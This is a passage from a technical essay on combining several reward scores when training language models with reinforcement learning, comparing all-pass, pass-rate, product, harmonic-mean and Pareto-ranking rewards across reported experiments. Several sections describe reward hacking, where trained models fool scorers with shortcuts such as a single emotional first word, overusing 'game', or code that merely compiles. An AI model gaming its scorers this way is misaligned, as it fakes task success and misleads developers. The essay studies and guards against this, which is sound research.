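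|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.25 (independent) | 0.125 | 66% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 90% |

The top row shows a model that produces only copies and compliments. Its outputs pass on style half the time and on content half the time, but never on both at once, so the all-pass reward is always zero and the model learns nothing from it.

Pass rates also vary between source texts, which further lowers the share of useful groups. If half the sources have a pass rate of 0.25 and the other half have 0, the average is still 0.125, but the share of groups that give a signal falls from 66% to 45%.

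The effect can be much larger in practice. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on prompts with one to five constraints that a program can check. Before training, the model met every constraint on 27% of the test prompts. If every prompt had that pass rate, more than 99% of groups of 16 responses would carry a signal, but only 17.7% did. Every response passed in another 17.4% of groups, and none passed in the remaining 65%.

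### Graded rewards near zero

Products and harmonic means rarely produce exact ties, because two different rewrites seldom get identical scores for style, content and fluency. But a model that has learned to copy its input may write the same text eight times, and then no way of combining the scores gives a signal. With a product, the rewrites also tie if one of the scores is exactly 0 for all of them, as the word score in *Keep it Simple* can be.

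The product and harmonic mean can be nearly sparse even when the rewards in a group aren't tied. If no rewrite has a style score above 0.01, all the products lie between 0 and 0.01, and all the harmonic means of the three scores lie between 0 and 0.03. The standard deviation is at most half the width of the range, so it can't exceed 0.005 for the product or 0.015 for the harmonic mean. By comparison, the all-pass reward has a standard deviation of 0.33 when one of eight rewrites passes.

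The model learns very little from such a group, as with the four near-copies of the rude post, unless the update divides by the standard deviation. In that case, it may learn from noise in the style score.

### Partial credit

The pass-rate reward is the share of checks that an output passes, so two failing outputs can get different rewards. With three independent checks, each passed with probability 0.2, 99.5% of groups of eight give a signal, compared with 6% under the all-pass reward. But in nearly all of these groups, the update only compares failures with one another.

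With thresholds of 0.5, the pass-rate reward doesn't help with the three failed rewrites of the rude post. The copy, the compliment and the attempt with broken grammar each fail one check, so they all earn 2/3. Suppose the group also contains E, "Your plan idiotic waste our money", which keeps the content but is both rude and ungrammatical:

| | Checks passed | Pass-rate reward | Advantage | Passes everything another does, and more |
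|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | Content, fluency | 2/3 | +0.58 | Better than E |
| B (compliment) | Style, fluency | 2/3 | +0.58 | No comparison |
| D (broken grammar) | Style, content | 2/3 | +0.58 | Better than E |
| E (rude and broken) | Content | 1/3 | −1.73 | Worse than A and D |

The group now gives a signal, but the update reinforces the copy and the compliment as strongly as it reinforces D. Passing one check makes up for failing another, just as in a weighted sum.

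The last column shows the alternative that Yamashita and colleagues propose. One output Pareto-dominates another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, the two are not ranked. The compliment passes on style but fails on content, and E does the reverse, so neither dominates.

Their method, POLPO, trains on these comparisons directly, without a reward. It gives each output a score,

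$$s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the output has become than it was under a fixed reference model, here the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. A Plackett–Luce model turns the scores into probabilities for rankings. It fills a ranking from the top, choosing each output from those that remain with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. Training then raises the total probability of all rankings that agree with the Pareto comparisons.

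Suppose a group has three outputs and the only comparison is that $y_1$ beats $y_3$. Three of the six possible rankings agree with it, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

The score of $y_2$ cancels out, so the update neither rewards nor penalises it. In the group of A, B, D and E, the compliment's score cancels out in the same way, but the update still rewards the copy because it is better than E. Without E, no rewrite dominates another, so POLPO has no signal either.

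### The FizzBuzz experiment

Yamashita and colleagues first compared the three approaches on a toy problem, the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz. A FizzBuzz program takes a number and returns "Fizz" if the number is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if by 5, "FizzBuzz" if by both, and otherwise the number itself. Each program tried three branches in order. For each branch, the policy chose a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check.

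This gives about 5.5 million possible programs, and only two pass all 60 checks, because the branch for 15 has to come first. Each training run sampled 512,000 programs in groups of eight. Under the all-pass reward, the policy keeps sampling at random until it finds a correct program, and it has only about a one-in-six chance of finding one in that many attempts.

The researchers also tried smaller ranges of divisors and other target numbers. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program:

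| Largest divisor | Target | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 and 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

POLPO needed roughly 100,000 programs in the three hardest settings, and the all-pass reward failed in all three. In the easiest setting, the all-pass reward succeeded in every run, while the pass-rate reward failed in one run.

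The pass-rate reward could also leave a policy stuck on programs that were almost right. When the target numbers are 3 and 11, 33 is the only number up to 60 that should return "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 programs, the policies trained on the pass rate passed 98.07% of the checks on average, but their chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

For example, a program might test whether a number is divisible by 3, then by 11, then by 33. It passes 59 of 60 checks and fails only on 33, because the branch for 3 catches that number first. Changing the first branch to test for 33 fixes that case but makes the program fail on the 19 other multiples of 3. The pass-rate reward drops from 59/60 to 41/60, so the update discourages the change even though it was half of the solution. POLPO does not penalise the change, because neither program Pareto-dominates the other.

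Such a flaw would be easier to spot with only three checks, because a model that always fails one can pass at most two-thirds of them.

### Coding and instruction following

The same researchers then trained language models on programming problems with unit tests (MBPP and APPS), on prompts with several checkable constraints (IFM5 and MulDimIF), and on maths questions that also had constraints on the form of the answer (MathIF). The figures are the percentage of test problems on which the model passed every check:

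| Task | Model | Before training | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF | Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, thinking off | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
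| MathIF, thinking on | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

POLPO came first throughout. The all-pass and pass-rate rewards were within about a point of each other, except on MathIF with thinking on, meaning that the model reasons at length before it answers.

Getting a signal from more groups did not reliably produce a better model. At the start of training on IFM5, the pass-rate reward gave a signal in 47.7% of groups and the all-pass reward in 17.7%, but the final scores differed by only 0.7 points. On MathIF with thinking on, the shares were 75.5% and 26.4%, and the pass-rate reward finished 8.1 points ahead.

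On MathIF with thinking off, the model trained on the pass rate met all the constraints on 76.0% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the all-pass model, but it answered fewer questions correctly (27.1% against 31.4%). The pass rate counts a correct answer as one check among two to four, so better formatting can make up for worse maths. The all-pass model both met all the constraints and answered correctly on four more questions out of 420 than the pass-rate model.

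POLPO's improvement seems to depend on combining Pareto comparisons with its own objective. When Yamashita and colleagues used the comparisons to set the advantages in an ordinary GRPO update, the smaller model scored 40.5 on MBPP, below both simple rewards. When they kept POLPO's objective but ranked outputs by pass rate, it scored 42.0. However, the GRPO version used a learning rate selected for the simple rewards.

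*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) also found little lasting difference between the two simple rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the pass-rate reward did clearly better early in training. By the end, it did slightly better with one attempt per problem but worse with many. The model solved nearly the same training problems under both rewards, with only 97 solved under one and not the other.

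None of these tasks is text editing. Unit test results are definite, but whether a rewrite passes depends on a threshold applied to an imperfect score. Conflicts between checks may also be more common in rewriting. In the coding and instruction-following experiments, at most about 1% of groups had outputs with differing results where no output Pareto-dominated another. The copy, the compliment and the attempt with broken grammar form such a group.

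### Layered rewards for code repair

A layered reward gives credit for meeting a condition only if the earlier conditions are also met. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix code that did not compile. A repair earned 0 if the code failed to compile, 0.5 if it compiled, and 1 if a second language model also judged it equivalent to a developer's repair. A binary version of the reward gave 1 for meeting both conditions and 0 otherwise.

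Two runs started from the same partly trained model. The run with the binary reward reached an accuracy of 0.475 and the run with the layered reward reached 0.480, a difference of two tasks on a test set of 400. About 30% of the attempts in the layered run earned the middle reward, so the layered reward often provided extra information, but this made almost no difference to accuracy.

The two runs differed more on other measures. Under the binary reward, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.8% to 84.3%, and the share of successful edit commands fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. Under the layered reward, these shares ended at 86.3% and 81.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the middle level supports stable training, and these figures are stronger evidence for that than the accuracy is. However, both runs started from a model already trained on the layered reward, so the comparison doesn't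 test the early stage, when an all-pass reward is sparsest.

They also tried rewarding repairs only for compiling. The share of repairs that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated. They attribute this to shortcuts that make the code compile without fixing the error. A reward for passing one easy check can provide a signal and still train the wrong behavior.

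### Remedies

Supervised training before reinforcement learning raises $p$ without changing the reward. Raising the pass rate on each of three independent checks from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the share of useful groups from 6% to 66%. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used half their training questions for this stage because their base model did not reliably produce the format needed to calculate the reward. For rewriting, the difficulty is finding examples, but a model needs only enough of them to pass the checks occasionally.

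Rewarding the share of edits that pass, as Ziegenbein and colleagues did, also avoids most ties. Their untrained model proposed about eight edits per argument, and 54.3% of these passed all three checks. If the reward required all eight edits to pass, and edits passed independently, fewer than 1% of edit lists would earn it and about 6% of groups of eight lists would give a signal. When the reward is the share, a good edit can make up for a bad one, but fluency still can't make up for lost meaning within a single edit. This method works only if the rewrite can be divided into separate edits.

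Developers could instead start with low thresholds and raise them as the model improves. About 90% or more of groups of eight give a signal when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so developers could raise the thresholds whenever $p$ nears 0.75. But low thresholds risk rewarding lopsided edits. With a content threshold of 0.20, the compliment would pass every check and get the same reward as the balanced edit, and the model might have to unlearn it later. None of the experiments described here tested rising thresholds.

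Larger groups are more likely to contain a pass, but each needs more rewrites. With $p$ at 0.008, 40% of groups of 64 carry a signal, compared with 6% of groups of eight. If the total is fixed at 512 rewrites, about three of the eight larger groups carry a signal, compared with about four of the 64 smaller ones. The model produces about four passing rewrites on average either way, so larger groups don't solve the shortage of passes unless the developer generates more rewrites in total.

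In *When Right Meets Wrong*, Li and colleagues compared groups of two and eight on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Across two models and four tests, accuracy was 0 to 3.3 percentage points higher with groups of eight.

Partial credit is the most direct remedy, but it again lets one score compensate for another. Making the credit small does not prevent this under GRPO. If no rewrite in a group passes every check, partial credit set to 1% of the full reward gives the same advantages as partial credit set to 50%, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

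A bonus for passing everything has the same limit. Ahmadi and colleagues used one reward that gives up to 15 points for the criteria an answer meets, subtracts up to 4.5 for violations, and adds 5 if the answer is perfect. Training on it raised accuracy on heart-related questions from 36.2% to 49.8%. A model trained on another of their rewards, which had no such bonus, reached 50.2%, so the bonus made no visible difference. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that binary rewards are too sparse for GRPO, but they did not test this by training a model on an all-pass reward.

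A layered reward limits compensation better, if the checks come in the right order. A developer could give 1/3 for passing on style, 2/3 for also passing on content, and 1 for also passing on fluency. The copy would earn 0, the compliment 1/3, the attempt with broken grammar 2/3 and the balanced edit 1. Without the balanced edit, the update would reinforce the attempt with broken grammar, discourage the copy, and neither reinforce nor discourage the compliment. But if no rewrite in a group passes on both style and content, this reward would still favour stock compliments over copies. If the order were content, fluency and then style, the copy would earn 2/3, more than either of the other failures.

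## How the scale and errors of the scores affect each rule

In practice, the style, content and fluency scores come from different models, each with its own range and errors. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same for all three, although the calculations so far have assumed that it does.

### Changing the scale of one score

Doubling every style score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged when the reward is a product of the scores. In a weighted sum, it has the same effect as doubling the weight on style. It also changes the balance in a harmonic mean, because it halves the reciprocal of the style score and leaves the other two unchanged.

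Adding a constant has the opposite effect. Raising every content score by 0.3 raises all the weighted sums equally, so the advantages don't change, but they do change under a product or harmonic mean. An all-pass reward stays the same under any change that keeps the scores in the same order, provided the developer moves the threshold to match.

Added constants matter because some similarity scores never get close to 0. If a content score never falls below 0.6, an edit that destroys the meaning still keeps at least 60% of the product it would have earned with perfect content. With the geometric mean of three scores, it keeps at least 84%.

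The table shows two changes to the scores of the four civil rewrites. The first halves every style score. The second squeezes the content scores into the range from 0.6 to 1, which raises the compliment's from 0.20 to 0.68. The figures are GRPO advantages in the group of four:

| Rule | Copy, original | Copy, style halved | Compliment, original | Compliment, content squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
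| Average | −0.42 | +0.71 | +0.09 | +0.98 |
| Product | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.29 | +0.93 |
| Harmonic mean | −1.36 | −1.51 | −0.20 | +0.86 |
| All-pass, threshold moved | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Halving the style scores makes the average reinforce the copy. Compressing the content scores into a narrower range makes the average, the product and the harmonic mean all reinforce the compliment almost as strongly as they reinforce the balanced edit. The product and harmonic mean no longer penalise the compliment heavily because none of its scores is very low any more. The all-pass reward would also reinforce the compliment if its content threshold stayed at 0.5.

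A developer can rescale content scores that fall between 0.6 and 1 to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 0.6 and dividing by 0.4. With a weighted sum, multiplying the content weight by 2.5 has the same effect.

### Sums and the most variable score

In a sum, a score's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and the GRPO advantage is that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards supplies 91% of the total's variance.

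Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of a readability score and BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy. The readability score varied more than BLEURT. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one English sentence it produced scored 0.99 for readability.

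When the researchers standardised each score within the group before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, but BLEURT rose to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained on the plain sum. The plain sum harmed the other two models less, and both beat their untrained versions. Standardising also makes the advantages independent of the scale of each score, so a sum can have the same invariance as a product.

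GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so a score with a small weight can still have a large influence. In an example from *ViRA* (2026), all 12 answers in a group are correct, and a tiny penalty on one of them gives that answer an advantage of −3.32. A wrong answer gets only −1 in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

### A harmonic mean with a tiny score

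DualRL's reward combines a classifier's probability with the probability that a reverse model reconstructs the source. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the reverse model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the sentence gets about 0.001.

When the content score $R_c$ is far smaller than the style score $R_s$, the term $b^2R_c$ in the denominator hardly matters, and the style score cancels out:

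$$R = \frac{(1+b^2)R_cR_s}{b^2R_c+R_s} \approx (1+b^2)R_c$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $R_c = 0.001$, raising the style score from 0.10 to 0.90 increases the reward by only 0.2%.

This could make copying the best strategy. Suppose the reverse model gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.9 when it starts from the copy and 0.5 when it starts from the balanced edit. The style scores are 0.05 for the copy and 0.80 for the balanced edit. The harmonic mean is then 0.16 for the copy and 0.0012 for the balanced edit, and the product also favours the copy, by 0.017 to 0.0008. Both rules favour the balanced edit if the sentence probability is replaced by its tenth root, which is the typical probability per token. The harmonic mean becomes 0.20 for the copy and 0.54 for the balanced edit.

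Luo and colleagues do not make clear which version of the content score they used. Their equation defines it as a probability, but their diagrams label it a log-probability. They describe no adjustment for length. A log-probability would not work in this formula, because it is negative and can make the denominator zero. With a style score of 0.80, improving the log-probability from −4 to −3 would change the reward from 20 to −60. DualRL did learn to change style, so either the implementation rescaled the score or much of the style change came from the other parts of its training.

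### Reading a product as a probability

The product of the scores gives the probability that a rewrite meets every requirement if the scores are calibrated probabilities and the judgements are independent for a given rewrite.

Wang and colleagues point out that separate probabilities do not determine the joint probability without an assumption such as independence. The balanced edit's scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90 are consistent with any joint probability from 0.50 to 0.80. The product, 0.58, is correct only if the judgements are independent. If they overlap as much as possible, the joint probability equals the lowest score, 0.80.

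The assumption allows fluency and content to be related across rewrites. In four datasets that Pauli and colleagues examined, the correlation between human ratings of the two ranged from about 0 to 0.76. The assumption would fail if, for example, a rater misread an ambiguous sentence and marked it down for both.

If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the rewrites it scores at 0.90 have the property it tests for. Many classifiers are overconfident and give scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a style classifier triples the correct log-odds. A rewrite with a true probability of 0.10 then scores 0.0014, and one with 0.20 scores 0.015, so a twofold difference becomes elevenfold. True probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 become scores of 0.93 and 0.999, which are nearly the same.

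Tripling the log-odds of the style score has almost the same effect on a product as cubing the score when it is low. A small improvement in style then raises the reward far more than doubling the content score does. Once style is fairly good, further improvement adds almost nothing to the reward. An all-pass reward with a style threshold of 0.5 would not change, because tripling the log-odds never moves a score across 0.5.

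The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled data. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024) applied it to the classifiers that supplied the rewards. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.133 to 0.016 for sentiment and from 0.267 to 0.111 for formality.

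They then trained Llama 2 to continue prompts in a negative and informal style. Calibration raised the share of informal texts from 59% to 66% but left the share of negative texts at 46%. The published share with both styles fell from 38.5% to 19.04%, but with 2,000 test texts every share should be a multiple of 0.05%, so 19.04% may be a misprint. A reward that ignored the classifiers' confidence, adding +1 for each style whose score reached 0.5 and −1 for each that didn't, worked better and produced both styles in 56.8% of texts. All these rewards were sums and the task had no source text to preserve, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration would help a product of scores in rewriting.

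### Errors in a chain of checks

An all-pass reward rejects a good edit if any one of its checks wrongly fails it. An edit with one fault can pass if the only check for that fault misses it.

Suppose each check passes 80% of the edits that lack the fault it looks for and 10% of those that have it, and that the checks' errors are independent. With three checks, a good edit passes all three with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, and an edit with one fault passes with probability $0.1 \times 0.8^2$, or 6%. A good edit is therefore eight times as likely to pass, and adding checks for other faults doesn't change this ratio. For 90% of good edits to pass all three checks, each check would have to pass 96.5% of them.

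The pass rate of 80% is realistic, since the fluency classifier that Ziegenbein and colleagues trained rejects about one in five acceptable edits. The share of faults that go undetected is invented.

These errors matter more when fewer of the model's edits are good. If half the edits are good and half have one fault, 11% of the rewarded edits are faulty, but this rises to 70% if only 5% are good and the rest have one fault each. A reward that works well late in training can therefore reinforce mostly faulty edits at the start.

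With graded rules, the effect of an error depends on which score is wrong. If the compliment's content score is 0.25 instead of 0.20, its average rises by 2%, its harmonic mean by 16% and its product by 25%. The all-pass reward stays at 0, but an error of the same size could change it from 0 to 1 if the score were near a threshold.

### Edits that fool the scorers

Random errors in the scores partly cancel out over many rewrites, but errors that a model learns to exploit do not. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting trained GPT-2 to reverse the sentiment of reviews, using a weighted sum of rewards. When they left out the rewards for fluency and naturalness on Yelp, the model learned to put one strongly emotional word at the start of a sentence and change little else.

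In a similar example from the same paper, a model trained with BLEU as its content score only added "great" to the front of "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". The similarity score was 95 out of 100.

The Yelp model's style accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 70.7% for human rewrites, but it fell to 58.4% when the researchers deleted the first word of every output. A fluency reward based on perplexity was not sensitive enough to prevent this reliance on the first word, so they added a discriminator trained to distinguish the model's output from real reviews. With the discriminator, deleting the first word lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

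On Amazon reviews, the model exploited a bias in the data. The word "game" appeared 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and 58 times in the positive ones, so the style classifier treated it as a sign of a bad review. When the model had to make positive reviews negative, it replaced ordinary nouns with "game", as in "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". It used the word 291 times in 500 reviews. Updating the classifier during training reduced this to 26.

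No combining rule can detect such edits, because all their scores are high. Suppose a model rewrites the rude post as "Respectfully, your plan is idiotic and will waste our money" and fools the style classifier into giving it 0.90, with 0.97 for content and 0.95 for fluency. It beats the balanced edit under every graded rule:

| | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Minimum | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
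| "Respectfully" edit | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C (balanced) | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 |

The all-pass reward at least doesn't prefer the trick, but it reinforces it just as strongly.

### How far the scores agree with people

Two studies from 2025 suggest that unreliable scores are a widespread problem. Pauli and colleagues found that content metrics agree with human ratings much more closely on the output of existing rewriting systems than on the study's own test set of 500 samples. BERTScore, which compares token embeddings, had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings on system output but only 0.11 on the test set. For BLEU, the figures were 0.57 and −0.17.

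They suggest that similarity looks like a good measure of content because successful system output happens to stay close to the source. A model in training may move away from that kind of output. Llama 3 70B, prompted to rate content with the intended style change in mind, reached 0.82 on the test set.

The other study, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared overall human ratings with the geometric mean of a style, a content and a fluency metric. The table shows the correlations:

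| Overall score | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, established metrics | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean, newly tested metrics | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 rating | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The first two rows use the same combining rule, so all of the improvement comes from better scores. Both rows somewhat overstate agreement with human ratings, because the researchers picked the metrics that agreed best with those same ratings. A language model is not always a better judge, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had correlations between 0.01 and 0.27.

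### Held-out scorers

A held-out scorer evaluates the trained model but is not part of its reward. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the model is probably exploiting the training scorer. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful and harmless, and used a larger reward model as the held-out scorer. When they trained on a sum of raw scores, the held-out score fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. The second pair of scorers in *AuthorMix* served the same purpose.

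However, a held-out scorer can make the same errors as the training scorer. Liu, Neubig and Wieting checked their Amazon results with a second classifier, which had a different architecture but was trained on the same biased reviews. It accepted 70.4% of the rewrites from the model that overused "game", 57.6% of those from the corrected model and 51.3% of the human rewrites. Changing the architecture was not enough to reveal the overuse, so a held-out scorer should also be trained on different data.

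## Which rules have produced balanced edits

A model's average scores can look balanced even if none of its edits are. For a model that alternates between the unchanged copy and the compliment, multiplying the average scores gives 0.29, but multiplying the scores for each edit and then averaging the results gives only 0.12.

The difference comes from the way style and content vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}[SC] = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \mathrm{Cov}(S,C)$$

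The average style and content scores multiply to 0.31, but the covariance is −0.19 because this model's edits have either good style or good content. Multiplying each edit's scores before averaging accounts for this, and also gives a lower bound on the share of edits that score above 0.5 on everything. An edit with any score of 0.5 or less has a product of at most 0.5, and no product exceeds 1. So if the products average $\bar P$, the share of such edits is at least $2\bar P - 1$, which is informative only when $\bar P$ is above 0.5.

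### When the winner is worse in one respect

Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, came closest to a direct comparison of combining rules for rewriting. To build their system, STAMP, they first fine-tuned Llama 2 on machine-made examples. The model then wrote ten rewrites of each source text. The rewrites with the highest and lowest rewards became the winner and loser of a pair, and training made the winner more likely relative to the loser. They repeated the sampling and pair training for several rounds.

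Only the ranking matters here, so the product and the geometric mean of the scores would select the same pairs. Under either rule, the winner can have a lower score than the loser on style, content or fluency. If the group contains only the copy, the compliment and the attempt with broken grammar, the compliment wins with a product of 0.19 and the copy loses with 0.05. The pair then teaches the model to accept a drop in content from 1.00 to 0.20. Liu and May found that when such reversals were common for one score, that score fell after training.

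A reversal is sometimes correct. The balanced edit also has lower content and fluency scores than the copy, but it should still get the higher reward. A rule that avoided every reversal on content would never rank a real edit above a copy.

Liu and May's remedy is to weight the product with exponents:

$$R = \mathrm{TSS}^{\alpha}\cdot \mathrm{MS}^{\beta}\cdot \mathrm{F}^{\gamma}$$

TSS is target style strength, MS is meaning similarity and F is fluency. In each round they count the pairs with a reversal on each score, and set the exponents in three steps:

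1. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at 1, they choose the smallest whole number $\alpha$ that gives style fewer reversals than meaning or fluency.
2. They then choose the largest whole number $\beta$ that still leaves meaning with more reversals than style.
3. Finally, they choose the largest whole number $\gamma$ that still leaves fluency with more reversals than either of the others.

No exponent can exceed 6. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the procedure still gives style the highest priority and fluency the lowest.

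Exponents can change which rewrite gets the highest reward. If $\beta$ is 2 in the group without the balanced edit, the attempt with broken grammar now has the highest reward, 0.13. The compliment's reward drops to 0.04, which is now the lowest, below the copy's 0.05.

Liu and May compared the plain and weighted products on a collection of 11 styles, including Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets. The plain product finished slightly higher overall, but the overall measure was the average plain product, which favours the version trained on it. With the plain product, meaning similarity fell sharply and the three scores ended far apart. With the weighted product, style ended at 0.75 and meaning and fluency at 0.80, and the only decline during training was a slight one in fluency.

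So a plain product can let one score fall far. The evidence that exponents prevent this is weaker, because it comes from a single run of each version, and the same models supplied the reward and did the evaluation. The weighted version's average product was 0.474, too low to guarantee that any particular share of its edits was balanced. Human raters did not compare the two versions, but they rated STAMP better than an earlier system, STEER, at keeping the meaning (1.48 against 1.24 out of 2) and worse on fluency (1.57 against 1.84). These ratings fit an order of priority that puts fluency last.

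Weighting helped little for converting sentences between informal and formal. Liu and May attribute this to the task being easier, so that the model more often produces rewrites that are good in every respect. STAMP's average product on this task was 0.828, so at least 65% of its rewrites scored above 0.5 on all three measures.

### Three signals instead of one

Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) tested whether to combine the scores at all in *STEER*. They trained GPT-2 Large with QUARK, a method that sorts rewrites into five levels by reward and labels the model's input with the level. The model learns what rewrites at each level look like, so a user can ask for the top level.

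One version gave the model a single label for the level of the product, and the other gave it separate labels for style, fluency and meaning, which allows 125 combinations instead of five. The compliment and the attempt with broken grammar have products of 0.19 and 0.17, so they would probably get the same product label. With separate labels, the model can distinguish the compliment's lost content from the other attempt's bad grammar.

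After 15,000 training steps, the results out of 100 were:

| Labels | Overall | Style | Fluency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the product | 19.9 | 42.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Three, one per score | 27.4 | 47.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 |

Every score rose, and the meaning score rose most. This experiment tests how much discarding information lowers the scores, not whether a product works better than a sum. A single label based on a sum would also merge different kinds of failure, but Hallinan and colleagues did not train that version.

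Neither version was balanced on average, because style scored far below content and fluency. The three averages multiply to 21.2 for the first version and 28.1 for the second. These products are close to the overall scores, so there is little sign that the model failed on style in some rewrites and on content or fluency in others. However, the averages cover 11 target styles, and differences between the styles could hide some of this pattern.

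### Separate scores in a policy update

Standardising the scores before adding them, as *GDPO* does, does not fully control how much each one counts. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that correlations between the scores also matter. The covariance between the sum and standardised score $k$ is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

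where $w_k$ is the score's weight and $\rho_{jk}$ is its correlation with score $j$.

Among the four civil rewrites, style and content have a correlation of −0.77, and fluency has weak negative correlations with both. With every weight at 1, the covariance with the total score is 0.09 for style, 0.02 for content and 0.65 for fluency. Style and content nearly cancel out, so fluency determines most of the advantage. This is why the attempt with broken grammar remained far below the copy even after standardising the scores.

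Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlations between the scores before adding them. In tool-use experiments with three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% over *GDPO*'s method, but accuracy on held-out tasks was no better with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. On maths problems where two rewards were almost identical, the correction gave the less important one a negative weight, and that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

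Two other methods are meant to stop a model from neglecting part of its task. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) standardises each dimension of quality separately, because a model can otherwise raise its total by neglecting dimensions that have few criteria. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight towards the criteria with the most room for improvement. Both methods still add up the scores, so a strong score can make up for a weak one within a single output.

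*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks recommendations, rescales each score so that the group's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It replaces values near 0 with a small positive floor, then takes a weighted geometric mean. Each of the three failed replies to the rude post has the group's lowest score on one measure. With equal weights and a floor of 0.01, the copy and the compliment would each get 0.22, the attempt with broken grammar 0.17 and the balanced edit 0.82. This is close to an all-pass reward without thresholds. But some rewrite always has the lowest content score, so in a group of good edits, one with a content score of 0.79 could drop to the floor because the others scored 0.80. *OneTrans-GSR* notes that the method does not guarantee improvement on every score.

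### A task on which almost every rule failed

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, reported a setting in which compensating and non-compensating rules failed alike. They trained two small Qwen models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so the minimum, the product, the harmonic mean and the all-pass reward were all the same rule. The figures are percentages:

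| Reward | 1.7B model: solved within four attempts | 1.7B model: correct and short | 4B model: solved within four attempts | 4B model: correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.0 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Correctness alone | 48.1 | 4.3 | 63.4 | 11.8 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 20.2 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
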